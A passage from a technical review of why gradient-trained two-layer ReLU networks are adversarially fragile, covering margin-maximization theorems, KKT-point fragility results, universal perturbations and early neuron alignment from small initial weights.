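where Γ is the covariance matrix of the starting weights and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If all the hidden weights are trained and there are at least d neurons, the network converges to the target, so its sensitivity becomes 1. Training therefore makes the network more sensitive if the target is steeper than the initial network, and less sensitive otherwise. In either case, nothing of the random start remains.

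With fewer neurons, the fully trained network learns only part of the target, and its test error (relative to always predicting zero) and its sensitivity add up to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But a network that always outputs zero has error 1 and sensitivity 0, which also add up to 1, so part of the apparent robustness comes from failing to learn the target.

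The random initialization matters more when training is incomplete. If only the output weights are trained and training stops early, what remains of the initial function increases both the error and the sensitivity, but this contribution disappears if training runs to completion. For lazy training of the hidden weights, Dohmatob and Bietti state that the initial network adds its full sensitivity without affecting the error. This cannot be right when there are at least d neurons. The error then tends to zero, and a quadratic function that matches the target in mean square also matches its gradient, so the sensitivity must tend to 1.

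Unlike clustered data, the regression problem also doesn't allow both robust and fragile solutions. Unlimited Gaussian data determine the target everywhere, so only one function fits them.

### Fragility that random weights do not explain

For networks with random weights, theory predicts a robust radius of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. For fully trained networks on clustered data, the fragility theorems give a radius of order 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters. With ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the two expressions are about 0.03 and 0.32. The trained network is far more robust than the random one, but its radius is still well below the attainable 0.707.

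Random weights also fail to explain why perturbations transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one network often fooled separately trained networks, but two independent random networks have nearly perpendicular gradients. In 1,000 dimensions, a gradient step just long enough to fool one network typically changes the other's output by only about 3% of that output's usual size. The universal direction Σ_j a_j w_j is also specific to one network's weights, so it shouldn't transfer either.

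Random components left over from initialization can make a trained network more fragile. But in the networks that the fragility theorems describe, the fragility comes from features of the data that the neurons have learned.

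## Why maximizing the margin can produce non-robust networks

After a network classifies all its training examples correctly, gradient flow keeps making it more confident relative to the size of its weights, which is called margin maximization. This also maximizes a linear classifier's robustness on the training set, but not necessarily a ReLU network's, because the ReLU networks that reach a given confidence with the smallest weights can be easy to fool. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues proved that when the training examples or clusters are nearly orthogonal, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximal margin is easy to fool.

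### The margin-maximization theorem

Write q_i = y_i f(x_i) for the network's confidence in the correct label of training example i. Scaling up the parameters raises every q_i without changing the predictions. The parameter-space margin removes this effect. With both layers trainable, it is

γ(θ) = min_i q_i / ‖θ‖².

Lyu and Li (2019) showed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that this margin tends to grow late in training. Their theorem applies once the average training loss falls below 1/n for the exponential loss, or (ln 2)/n for the logistic loss. A single misclassified example would keep the loss from falling that far, so the network must already classify every training example correctly.

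The margin itself can dip for short periods, but a smoothed version of it never decreases. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is

γ̃(θ) = −ln(n L(θ)) / ‖θ‖²,

which differs from γ by at most (ln n)/‖θ‖². Since ‖θ‖ grows without limit, the difference vanishes.

The proof separates the growth of θ from changes in its direction θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖. For a two-layer network, Lyu and Li's central inequality is

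d ln γ̃/dt ≥ 2 ‖dθ̂/dt‖² / (d ln ‖θ‖/dt).

The right side is positive whenever the direction changes, so every turn increases the smoothed margin. But the margin has an upper bound, so the turning must become slow compared with the growth of ln ‖θ‖. Lyu and Li used this to show that every limit point of θ̂ lies in the direction of a KKT point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example.

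This problem is equivalent to maximizing γ. In any fixed direction, the smallest parameters that meet the constraints have ½‖θ‖² = 1/(2γ), which decreases as the margin γ increases.

Lyu and Li did not prove that the direction converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from standard layers, such as ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. They showed that the path of θ̂ has finite length, so θ̂ converges. Together, the two results show that once the loss is below the threshold, gradient flow on such a homogeneous network converges in direction to a KKT point, while the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. This holds for every width and every starting point from which training reaches the threshold.

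### The condition on a single neuron

At a KKT point, each training example has a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, and every neuron satisfies

w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i,

b_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij.

Here s_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on example i and 0 if it is inactive. If the neuron's value before the ReLU is exactly zero, s_ij can be any number between 0 and 1. The multiplier λ_i is zero unless q_i = 1, the lowest confidence the constraints allow.

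A neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. If the neuron has a positive output weight, the sum adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones. Under the exponential loss, example i contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−q_i), where q_i is the network's confidence on that example. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest q_i come to dominate the gradient, so only they can contribute to the sum.

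The multiplier λ_i is the same for all neurons, so each neuron's weight vector includes every example on which the neuron is active, in proportion to that example's multiplier. A neuron that is active on examples from five clusters therefore cannot specialize in one of them. To do so, it would have to be inactive, or exactly at its threshold, on examples from the other four.

### Margins in parameter space and input space

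The input-space margin is the distance from a data point to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier w·x, this distance is |w·x|/‖w‖, so the classifier with the smallest weights for a given confidence is also farthest from the training examples. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved that gradient flow on a fully connected linear network of any depth reaches the global optimum of the margin problem. Training such a network therefore produces the most robust linear classifier for the training set.

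On clustered data, even that classifier is fragile. If the examples are K orthonormal centers, the classifier is x ↦ (Σ_k y_k μ_k)·x. Its output is 1 or −1 at each center, and its gradient has length √K, so a perturbation of length 1/√K reaches the decision boundary. A ReLU network can be much more robust because it can respond to different directions near different clusters, but the parameter-space margin does not measure whether it does so.

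For a ReLU network, the parameter-space margin γ gives only a lower bound, γ/Λ, on the distance to the decision boundary, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network with normalized parameters θ̂. Training can increase both γ and Λ, in which case the bound may not improve.

Lyu and Li measured both margins in a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the parameter-space margin, with each layer normalized separately, rose from 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.18 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 21. Robustness to Euclidean perturbations also improved, but not in proportion. From epoch 935 to epoch 10,000, the parameter-space margin grew by a factor of 2.6, while robust accuracy improved little or not at all at some perturbation sizes. A larger parameter-space margin can therefore accompany better robustness, but the size of its increase does not show how much robustness has improved.

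### Small weights favor averaging

A small example shows how the two margins can conflict. Suppose the training set consists of K1 positive and K2 negative examples, all orthonormal, and the network has no biases. A neuron with weight vector w and output weight v adds ½(‖w‖² + v²) to the objective ½‖θ‖². Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Among these rescalings, the added term is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, where it equals |v|‖w‖.

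A network can give every positive example an output of 1 by using a separate neuron for each. Each neuron needs v w = μ_k, which has length 1, so the lengths for all K1 neurons add up to K1. Alternatively, a single averaging neuron can handle the whole class with v w = μ_1 + … + μ_K1. This vector has inner product 1 with every positive example, but its length is only √K1.

For K1 = K2 = 5, half the sum of the squared weights is 2√5 ≈ 4.47 with the two averaging neurons and 10 with the ten separate neurons. No bias-free network can have a value below 2√5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the outputs of a neuron with |v| = ‖w‖ on the K1 orthonormal examples of the first class add up to at most √K1 times half its squared weights. The outputs for that class must add up to at least K1, so its neurons contribute at least √K1 to the total, and the other class's neurons likewise contribute at least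 √K2.

The table below compares these networks with the robust network from the section on attainable robustness, which has one neuron per cluster and a threshold of 0.293. The radii apply at the cluster centers, and the two classes have the same number of clusters.

| Network | ½‖θ‖², 10 clusters | Radius, 10 clusters | ½‖θ‖², 100 clusters | Radius, 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One averaging neuron per class, no biases | 4.47 | 0.32 | 14.1 | 0.10 |
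| One neuron per cluster, no biases | 10 | 0.41 | 100 | 0.14 |
| One neuron per cluster, negative biases | 14.7 | 0.71 | 147 | 0.71 |

In this table, the squared parameter norm increases with robustness. Separating the clusters improves the radius only slightly, and most of the improvement comes from the biases. Biases increase the squared norm because they are parameters themselves and because the other weights must grow to keep the output at the center at 1. With inputs of length √d, which the theorems use, biases add even more relative to the other weights. For d = 1,000, adding them multiplies the squared norm of the separate neurons by about 13, compared with 1.5 for inputs of length 1.

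Vardi and colleagues make a similar comparison for d orthogonal examples in d dimensions. Removing the biases from their robust network and halving its weight vectors does not change the output at any example. However, a perturbation of length 2√2/√d on the unit scale (0.09 for d = 1,000) is then enough to change a prediction.

### The fragility theorems

The norm comparison shows which networks have small parameter norms, but training is only guaranteed to reach a KKT point, which may not have the smallest norm. The theorems therefore cover all KKT points.

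Theorem 4.1 of Vardi and colleagues concerns m training examples of length √d. At least a fraction c of them must belong to each class. If p is the largest inner product between two different examples, in absolute value, the number of examples must satisfy

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Then for every KKT point of the two-layer ReLU network with biases, one vector z = η Σ_i y_i x_i fools the network on the whole training set. Subtracting z from any positive example changes the output from 1 to −1 or lower, and adding z to any negative example changes it from −1 to 1 or higher. On the unit scale, the length of z is at most

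18√2/(c√m).

With balanced classes, this bound is below 0.707 only when there are more than 5,184 examples, which requires a dimension above 15,000. But much of the bound's constant comes from simplifications at the end of the proof. For m orthogonal examples in a dimension much larger than m, the vector constructed in the proof has length about 4/√m, which is below 0.707 when there are more than 32 examples.

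Frei and colleagues extended the result from training examples to new ones. Their data come from K noisy clusters that satisfy the near-orthogonality condition given earlier, with noise length α of at most 1. The training set must have at least K ln² d examples, so that every cluster very likely appears in it. Its size also has an upper limit, which grows faster than any power of d. In an exponentially large training set, some noisy examples would land near the center of a cluster with the other label, and a network that fits them would be fitting noise. For ten very tight clusters in 3,400 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, the theorems cover training sets of about 660 to 500,000 examples.

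Under these conditions, Theorem 3.1 guarantees that with high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies nearly all fresh examples correctly. Theorem 4.2 adds that a single vector

z = η Σ_k y_k μ_k

changes the network's prediction on nearly all of them, where y_k is the label of cluster k. On the unit scale, its length is at most a constant times 1/(c√K), where each class contains at least a fraction c of the clusters. The theorem does not give the constant, so it describes how the radius shrinks as the number of clusters grows and does not predict its value for ten clusters.

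### Why every KKT point is fragile

For orthonormal examples and a network without biases, a short argument shows why no KKT point escapes. Take the inner product of the condition for w_j with one training example x_i. All other examples are orthogonal to x_i and drop out, which leaves

w_j·x_i = λ_i y_i v_j s_ij.

Suppose that neuron j has a positive output weight and x_i is a negative example. The right side cannot be positive. If it were negative, the neuron would be inactive on x_i, which would make s_ij and the right side zero, a contradiction. The right side must therefore be zero, so positive neurons contain no component of any negative example. By the same argument, negative neurons contain no component of any positive example.

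At a positive example, the entire output thus comes from the positive neurons. Every negative neuron receives an input of exactly zero there, so the slightest push in the right direction activates it. At the negative examples, the negative neurons together must produce an output of exactly −1. (It cannot be stronger, because the multiplier of that example would then be zero and the neurons would not contain the example at all.)

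An attacker can add η times the sum of all negative examples to a positive example. The positive neurons' activations do not change, because their weights are orthogonal to this perturbation. The negative neurons become active, and each of the K2 negative examples in the sum lowers the output by η. The output falls from 1 to 1 − ηK2 and reaches zero at η = 1/K2. At that point the perturbation has length 1/√K2, which is 0.45 with five negative examples and 0.14 with fifty. This length does not depend on the number of neurons or on how much each one contributes to the output.

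In their general proof, Vardi and colleagues have to account for biases and for examples that are only nearly orthogonal. The inner product of y_i x_i with Σ_l y_l x_l contains one large term, ‖x_i‖², and m − 1 small terms of unknown sign. The limit on m ensures that the large term outweighs the sum of the small ones. Subtracting z therefore lowers the input of every positive neuron and raises the input of every negative one.

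A negative neuron may now start below its threshold, so raising its input would at first have no effect. Vardi and colleagues bound how far below it can be, then divide the perturbation into two parts. The first part brings all the negative neurons to their thresholds, and the second lowers the output by at least 2. They can bound how fast the output falls because the negative neurons must contain enough of the negative examples for the network to classify them correctly.

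With noisy clusters, some training examples may have a confidence above 1, so their multipliers are zero. Frei and colleagues therefore add up the contributions of all examples in a cluster. They show that the positive neurons together have a component of similar size along each positive cluster, and the negative neurons have one along each negative cluster. Because of these components, a new example from a positive cluster gets a large positive output, which gives the accuracy guarantee. The same components make the output near that example depend on the directions of all the other clusters too, so small changes in many directions add up.

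### Universal perturbations and the nearest-neighbor rule

The vector z is a universal perturbation up to sign. In the theorem of Frei and colleagues, its direction depends only on the cluster centers and their labels, so it also fools networks trained on separate samples of the same clusters. This could explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on disjoint halves of MNIST. However, the theorems cover only two-layer ReLU networks and do not explain transfer between different architectures.

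Both theorems hold at every width because the proofs use only the total contribution of the positive neurons and the total contribution of the negative neurons.

The nearest-neighbor rule withstands this perturbation because it compares distances and never adds up evidence from many clusters. Start from a positive center and subtract z = η Σ_k y_k μ_k. The inner product with the starting center falls to 1 − η, and the inner product with each negative center rises to η. However many negative centers there are, none is closer than the starting center until η exceeds 1/2. With a hundred tight clusters, z must then have a length of about 5. In the bias-free averaging network, the hundred small changes add up, and a length of 0.1 is enough. (The shortest perturbation that fools the nearest-neighbor rule aims at a single rival cluster and has length of about 0.707.)

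### Experiments on random points

Vardi and colleagues tested the prediction on points drawn at random from a sphere of radius √d, each with a random label. They used dimensions d from 100 to 1,000 and training sets of d^0.5 to d^1.5 examples, or about 32 to 31,600 for d = 1,000. The networks had 1,000 neurons, and each experiment used five random seeds.

To get close to a KKT point, they trained until the exponential loss was below 10⁻³⁰. With a constant learning rate, the gradient would have become too small long before that, so they started the rate at 10⁻⁵ and raised it by 10% every 100 iterations. They counted an example as on the margin if its confidence was within 10% of the lowest in the training set.

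All the examples in the smallest training sets were on the margin, as were at least 92% of those in the larger sets. In every setting, a shift along z of far less than √d changed the prediction for every example on the margin. When the number of examples equaled the dimension, the size of the perturbation needed to change these predictions was almost the same for networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons, as the theorem predicts.

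These experiments go well beyond what the theorem covers. Among 32 random points in 1,000 dimensions, the largest inner product is typically about 100, so the explicit condition would allow only three examples. The theorem's limit on dataset size therefore seems to come from the proof, and Vardi and colleagues conjecture that it can be relaxed considerably. The experiments do not show how the perturbation affects fresh examples, because random labels contain no pattern that applies to new data.

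### How restrictive the assumptions are

The conclusion, as well as the proof, depends on the examples being nearly orthogonal. Suppose two positive examples have length 1 and inner product r, and a network without biases must output at least 1 on both. Half the sum of its squared weights must be at least √(2/(1 + r)) with one shared neuron, and at least 2 with two separate neurons if r is zero or negative. Sharing therefore needs smaller weights only if r is above −1/2, which means an angle of less than 120° between the examples. When examples of one class point in nearly opposite directions, separate neurons can fit them with smaller weights.

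Most of the conditions that Vardi and colleagues place on the data need to hold only for the examples on the margin, so the training set may be arbitrarily large and contain clusters. The result then guarantees perturbations only for the examples on the margin, and the size of the perturbations depends on the number of these examples. Frei and colleagues point out that it is not clear in advance when the margin examples will meet the conditions.

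The clustered theorem avoids this problem but limits the number of clusters. For randomly placed centers with α = 1, K can grow only like √d, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also covers only data for which a linear classifier would suffice, because its conditions imply that the linear classifier Σ_k y_k μ_k labels nearly all new examples correctly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the fragility extends to many more clusters, including data that no linear classifier can separate. The experiments of Vardi and colleagues support this, because they used random labels on 31,600 random points in 1,000 dimensions, which a linear classifier cannot fit.

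The bound is also uninformative when there are few clusters or when nearly all of them have the same label. If one class has a single cluster, c is 1/K and the bound 1/(c√K) becomes √K, which is larger than any perturbation of interest. This may be a weakness of the proof, because the bias-free averaging network still has a radius of 1/√K in that case.

#### Homogeneity and finite training

The margin theorem applies only to homogeneous networks. This allows biases in the hidden layer of a two-layer network but rules out skip connections and most biases in deeper networks. The predicted behavior still appears in some networks that the theorem doesn't cover. In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the margin also kept growing in convolutional networks with biases. Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins of individual training examples converged in a DenseNet, an image classifier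 with both skip connections and biases.

For ReLU networks, the theorem covers gradient flow but not gradient descent. Lyu and Li's version for gradient descent requires the network's output to be twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, which holds for activations that raise the ReLU to a power above 2 but not for the ReLU itself. They list extending the result to non-smooth networks as an open problem.

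Training also reaches a KKT point only in the limit, and approaches it slowly. Lyu and Li prove that gradient flow passes through approximate KKT points after a finite time, but the two fragility theorems assume that the conditions hold exactly. The theorems therefore do not establish how fragile a network is when training stops at an ordinary loss, such as 0.01, and neither do the experiments with a loss of 10⁻³⁰.

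#### KKT points that are not optimal

The bias-free network with one neuron per cluster shows that a network can satisfy the KKT conditions without being even a local optimum. When the examples are orthonormal, it satisfies the conditions with every λ_i set to 1 and s_ij set to 0 wherever a neuron's input is exactly zero. To see that it is not a local optimum, suppose clusters 1 and 2 are both positive. Changing neuron 1's weight vector from μ_1 to μ_1 + εμ_2 raises the objective by ε²/2. Neuron 1 then contributes ε to the output at μ_2, so neuron 2 can shrink, which lowers the objective by about ε. For small ε the objective falls overall, and every constraint still holds.

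Vardi, Shamir and Srebro construct a dataset on which gradient flow from a random start has a positive probability of converging to a KKT point that is not a local optimum of the margin-maximization problem. In their illustration, one neuron's weights grow without limit while another's never change, so the second neuron's share of the total parameter norm shrinks to zero. If every neuron's input is nonzero on every training example, a KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network must be a local optimum, but not necessarily a global one.

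This objection does not affect the fragility theorems because they cover every KKT point, including the global optimum, so even maximizing the margin perfectly would not restore robustness. But it does weaken the explanation based on weight norm. Averaging may be the solution with the smallest weight norm, but the margin theorem does not guarantee that training finds it. Which KKT point training reaches depends on how the neurons' weights change from their initial values.

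## How neurons align early in training

Training that starts from very small weights has two phases. In the alignment phase, the neurons turn toward a few directions that depend on the data, while they are still so small that the network's output stays close to zero. In the growth phase, the neurons get larger but mostly keep their directions, and the loss falls.

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) first described this process in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They trained a network with 200 neurons to fit five points on a line. With small initial weights, the network usually learned straight segments between neighboring points, while larger initial weights gave an irregular curve. The positions at which neurons switch on and off first gathered at a few places while the loss barely changed, and then the loss fell.

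### The direction equation

Take a two-layer ReLU network without biases and train both layers. (Adding a constant coordinate to every input has the same effect as a bias.) Each neuron starts with |v_j| = ‖w_j‖ = ε, where ε is very small. While the outputs are near zero, every training example has the same weight g in the gradient, which is 1 for the exponential loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss. The examples that activate a neuron with weight vector w together exert the pull

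D(w) = (g/n) Σ_{i: w·x_i > 0} y_i x_i,

and gradient flow becomes

dw_j/dt = v_j D(w_j),  dv_j/dt = w_j·D(w_j).

The quantities v_j² and ‖w_j‖² change at the same rate, so they stay equal, and v_j keeps its sign s_j. Writing w_j as a length r_j times a direction u_j of length 1 gives two separate equations:

d ln r_j/dt = s_j u_j·D,

du_j/dt = s_j (D − (u_j·D) u_j).

In the second equation, the direction equation, the expression in parentheses is the part of D perpendicular to the neuron. A positive neuron therefore turns toward the sum of the examples that activate it, each multiplied by its label, and a negative neuron turns away from that sum.

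The length r_j does not appear in the direction equation, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. Growth takes much longer because the length only multiplies by a constant factor per unit of time. An aligned neuron grows at the rate ‖D‖, so it needs a time of about

ln(1/ε)/‖D‖

to reach a length of order 1. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴ doubles this time but leaves the time needed for turning unchanged.

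The loss function affects this phase only through g. For labels of ±1, half the squared error also gives g = 1, so results about alignment in regression apply to classification. The growth phase, however, depends on the loss.

### Extremal vectors

The pull D depends only on which examples activate the neuron. Maennel and colleagues divide the possible weight vectors into sectors, each containing the vectors that activate the same examples, so D is constant within a sector. They then define, for directions u of length 1,

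G(u) = u·D(u).

G increases as a positive neuron turns, at a rate of ‖D‖² times the squared sine of the neuron's angle to D, and decreases as a negative neuron turns. An extremal vector is a direction at which G has a strict local maximum or minimum. A neuron pointing in this direction is parallel to the pull of its sector and stops turning.

Many sectors contain no extremal vector because their pull points into another sector. A neuron in such a sector follows the pull across the border, where the set of active examples changes, and then moves under a new pull. A neuron that no example activates does not move.

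Maennel and colleagues concluded that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, a network of any width can learn only finitely many functions from a given dataset. Part of their proof is informal. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version of the alignment result for initial weights of finite size. It requires data in general position, which excludes exact coincidences such as orthogonal points, and a function G without saddle points. If the initial scale λ is below a threshold, neurons align with extremal vectors or become inactive on all the data by the time

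κ ln(1/λ)/D_max,

where D_max is the largest possible length of the pull and κ is any chosen constant below 1/3. The result excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they should turn toward, since these can take arbitrarily long. The threshold depends on the data and on how many such neurons one excludes, but not on the network's width.

### Two clusters in a plane

Suppose the training set consists of two orthogonal centers, μ_1 = (1, 0) and μ_2 = (0, 1), both with the label +1. A positive neuron whose direction lies between them is active on both. With the exponential loss, its pull is D = (1/2, 1/2), which points along the diagonal at 45° and has length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If ψ is the neuron's angle to the diagonal, the direction equation becomes dψ/dt = −sin ψ/√2, with the solution

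tan(ψ/2) = tan(ψ_0/2) e^(−t/√2).

The table follows a neuron that starts 10° from μ_1, so ψ_0 = 35°, with a length of 10⁻⁷.

| Time | Angle from μ_1 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0° | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 36.2° | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 43.9° | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 45.0° | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 45.0° | 0.13 |

The neuron's weight vector grows only along the diagonal. Its perpendicular component stays at its initial value of 0.57 × 10⁻⁷, so it becomes a smaller share of the vector's length. By time 5 the neuron is almost aligned with the diagonal, but its contribution to the output at each center is still below 10⁻¹¹. At time 20 it contributes only about 0.01.

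From then on, the output is large enough to weaken the pull of the examples. Here the output is the same at both centers, so their pulls weaken equally and the neuron stays on the diagonal. In general, neurons can turn again as they grow. In an experiment by Boursier and Flammarion with three correlated points, all the positive neurons first aligned with one extremal vector and then moved to a different common direction.

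### Neurons that miss some of the examples

By contrast, a neuron that starts at 120° from μ_1 is active on μ_2 but not on μ_1, so its pull is μ_2/2. It grows along μ_2, while its component along μ_1 stays at −0.5 × 10⁻⁷. Its angle from μ_1 falls toward 90° but never passes it, so the neuron ends up pointing at a single center, μ_2.

The same happens with any number of orthogonal examples of length 1. While example i activates neuron j,

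d(w_j·x_i)/dt = v_j g y_i/n,

and otherwise w_j·x_i does not change. An example that does not activate a neuron at the start therefore never will. If a negative example activates a positive neuron, their inner product falls to zero and stays there. A positive neuron thus ends up pointing along the sum of the positive examples that activated it at the start.

A randomly initialized neuron is active on about half of the examples. With five orthogonal positive examples, one positive neuron in 32 starts out active on all of them. With fifty examples, about one in 10¹⁵ does.

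Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, assume that such neurons exist. For regression on orthonormal inputs, they require at least one positive neuron active on every positively labeled example and one negative neuron active on every negatively labeled example. With random initial weights, meeting this condition takes a width exponential in the number of examples. They prove that gradient flow from sufficiently small weights then fits the data exactly. As the initial weights shrink, the result approaches a network with two distinct neurons, one averaging the positive examples and the other the negative ones, with each example weighted by its label. Averaging gives the smallest parameter norm, as it does in the margin problem.

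The neurons that average the most examples grow fastest, so they dominate. For K orthonormal examples with labels ±1 and g = 1, a neuron that averages m of them has a pull of length √m/K. Suppose two neurons start with length 10⁻⁷, one averaging five examples and the other four. When the first reaches length 1, the second has a length of about 0.18, and its contribution v_j‖w_j‖ is about 3% of the first neuron's. Smaller initial weights widen this gap.

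#### Incremental learning

In a narrower network, probably no neuron is active on all the examples of a class. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, worked out what happens then, again for regression with orthonormal inputs. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, the network learns in sudden steps:

1. Each small neuron points along the label-weighted sum of the examples that activated it at the start, have the same sign as its output weight and are not yet fitted.
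2. The logarithm of its length grows at a rate equal to the length of its pull.
3. The first neuron to reach a noticeable size quickly fits all the examples in its sum.
4. Those examples stop pulling, so the remaining small neurons turn toward the sums of what is left, and the process repeats.

Between abrupt drops in the loss, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the drops occurred at the times Town and colleagues had predicted from the initial weights and the data.

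The network can fit all the data only if, at the start of training, each example activates at least one neuron with the right output sign. A random neuron meets this condition for a given example with probability 1/4, so a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples is enough. For 1,000 examples divided evenly between the two signs, 40 neurons suffice with a probability of about 99%.

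These networks still average large groups of examples. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples with its sign. If it fitted exactly half, and all labels were ±1, the neurons for n₊ positive examples would contribute

√(n₊/2) + √(n₊/4) + √(n₊/8) + … ≈ 2.4 √n₊

to ½‖θ‖², compared with √n₊ for a single averaging neuron. Town and colleagues prove that, for labels of ±1 and widths that are not extremely large, the network's total is very likely at most five times the minimum.

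The steps would be less sharp with the exponential or logistic loss, because a correctly classified example still contributes a small gradient.

### How noise changes the average

Exactly orthogonal points are a borderline case. If μ_1 and μ_2 instead have a small positive inner product c, then as the neuron that starts at 120° grows along μ_2, its inner product with μ_1 rises by c times the length it gains. This inner product starts at −0.5 × 10⁻⁷, so μ_1 activates the neuron once it has gained a length of 0.5 × 10⁻⁷/c. For c = 0.01, this length is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the neuron turns to the diagonal while it is still tiny. For c = 10⁻⁸, the length is 5, which the neuron could reach only well into the growth phase. If c is negative, growth along μ_2 moves the neuron further from activation by μ_1.

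The important quantity is therefore the size of the inner products relative to the initial weights. Boursier and colleagues similarly remark that their analysis extends to nearly orthogonal data if the inner products are no larger than about the initial scale. For much larger inner products, they consider the problem as hard as the general case.

When clusters are noisy, examples from different clusters can have inner products of either sign. Suppose a positive neuron starts with a negative component along the center of some positive cluster, typically about −ε/√d. As the neuron grows to a length r along the centers of other clusters, its inner products with the noise in that cluster's examples reach about αr/√d in size, with random signs. Once r is well above ε/α, these random terms dominate, and about half of the cluster's examples activate the neuron. Their gradient contributions add up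 along the cluster's center, and the other half soon activate the neuron too. With α = 0.1, this process begins before the neuron has grown much beyond ten times its initial length.

Examples from negative clusters that activate a positive neuron push it away from their cluster's center until few or none of them activate it. The neuron should therefore approach the class average direction, even if it was inactive on several of the class's clusters at the start. This argument is an estimate rather than a proof, and it requires initial weights much smaller than the noise.

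Min and Vidal conjecture this outcome for ReLU networks with small initial weights, sufficient width, little noise and enough data. Their theorem is more limited. When the training set consists of the exact centers, a positive neuron that gets close to the class average direction during the alignment phase stays close until the phase ends. The theorem does not show that neurons starting elsewhere get close to that direction.

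They also trained 2,000 neurons on ten noisy clusters, six of them positive, with initial weights of about 10⁻⁷ each. The neurons that contributed most to the output all pointed along one of the two class average directions. This supports the conjecture but does not show how much the noise contributed. Even without noise, positive neurons that start with a positive component along all six positive centers grow fastest, and around 16 of the roughly 1,000 positive neurons would have started this way.

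### When alignment prevents fitting

Alignment produces a sparse network, meaning that a few neurons could compute the same function no matter how many the network has. Boursier and Flammarion show that alignment can also prevent the trained network from fitting simple data.

Their example is a regression problem with three points and a ReLU network with biases. Inputs of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels of 1, 0.1 and 1 satisfy its conditions. Two neurons can fit these points exactly, but the data have only one extremal vector, the label-weighted average of the three inputs, which is active on all of them. During the alignment phase, every positive neuron that is active on any of the points turns toward this vector. The network then behaves like a single neuron and converges to the least-squares line, which predicts 0.7 at all three points.

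A positive neuron active only on the rightmost point could reduce the error, but no such neuron remains. Every positive neuron has either aligned with the common direction or is inactive on all the data, and adding a negative neuron to the least-squares line increases the loss. This failure occurs at every width, including the infinite-width limit. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss are consistent with this result because they assume a smooth activation or infinitely many training examples.

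The failure depends on the starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion assume |v_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ at the start, which ensures that every output weight keeps its sign during training. In one experiment without this condition, some output weights changed sign early in training and the network fit the three points. In another, training failed even without the condition, and the network became equivalent to one with five neurons when eight were necessary. Boursier and Flammarion expect that the same failure can occur in classification, but this is still an open question.

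On clustered data, aligning neurons with the average directions of the two classes does not cause this failure, because two neurons aligned this way are enough to classify the examples correctly.

### Stochastic gradient descent and deeper networks

Most of these theorems concern gradient flow. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove alignment for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time. They train both layers of a finite-width network to fit a linear function y = βθ·x of Gaussian inputs, where θ has length 1. With four or more neurons, infinitely many networks compute this function exactly even though some of their neurons point in directions other than θ and −θ. Training from small weights nevertheless brings every neuron close to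 θ or −θ and keeps it there while the network fits the function.

In this setting, it hardly matters which examples activate a neuron at the start. For Gaussian inputs, the average pull from the half that activates a neuron is βθ/2, whichever half that is. The initial weights determine only how much each neuron contributes in the end. In the orthogonal case, by contrast, the initially active examples determine the neuron's final direction. Noisy clusters fall between these two cases, and neither theorem covers them. Town and colleagues list clusters with orthogonal centers as future work.

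Much less is known about deeper networks. A neuron in a later layer takes its inputs from other neurons whose weights are also changing, so the pull on it is no longer a fixed sum of training examples. Maennel and colleagues observed that deep networks learn the same simple functions from small initial weights, but they analyzed only networks with one hidden layer. Boursier and Flammarion mention a 2024 result by Kumar and Haupt that describes early alignment in more general architectures. That result assumes that gradient flow has a unique solution and does not specify how small the initial weights must be.

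*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies how gradient descent leaves the region where all weights are near zero. Along the fastest escape direction, the largest singular value of the ℓ-th layer's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, a factor of 2 in layer 16. Later layers therefore respond most strongly to one input direction. This resembles alignment, but it does not determine whether that direction averages several clusters or represents one. The paper suggests that training then moves from one saddle point to the next, as in the orthogonal case, but its proof covers only the first escape.

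## Feature averaging

A feature-averaging network has, in effect, only two neurons, one along the class average direction of each class:

F(x) = max(0, Σ_{k ≤ K1} μ_k·x) − max(0, Σ_{k > K1} μ_k·x).

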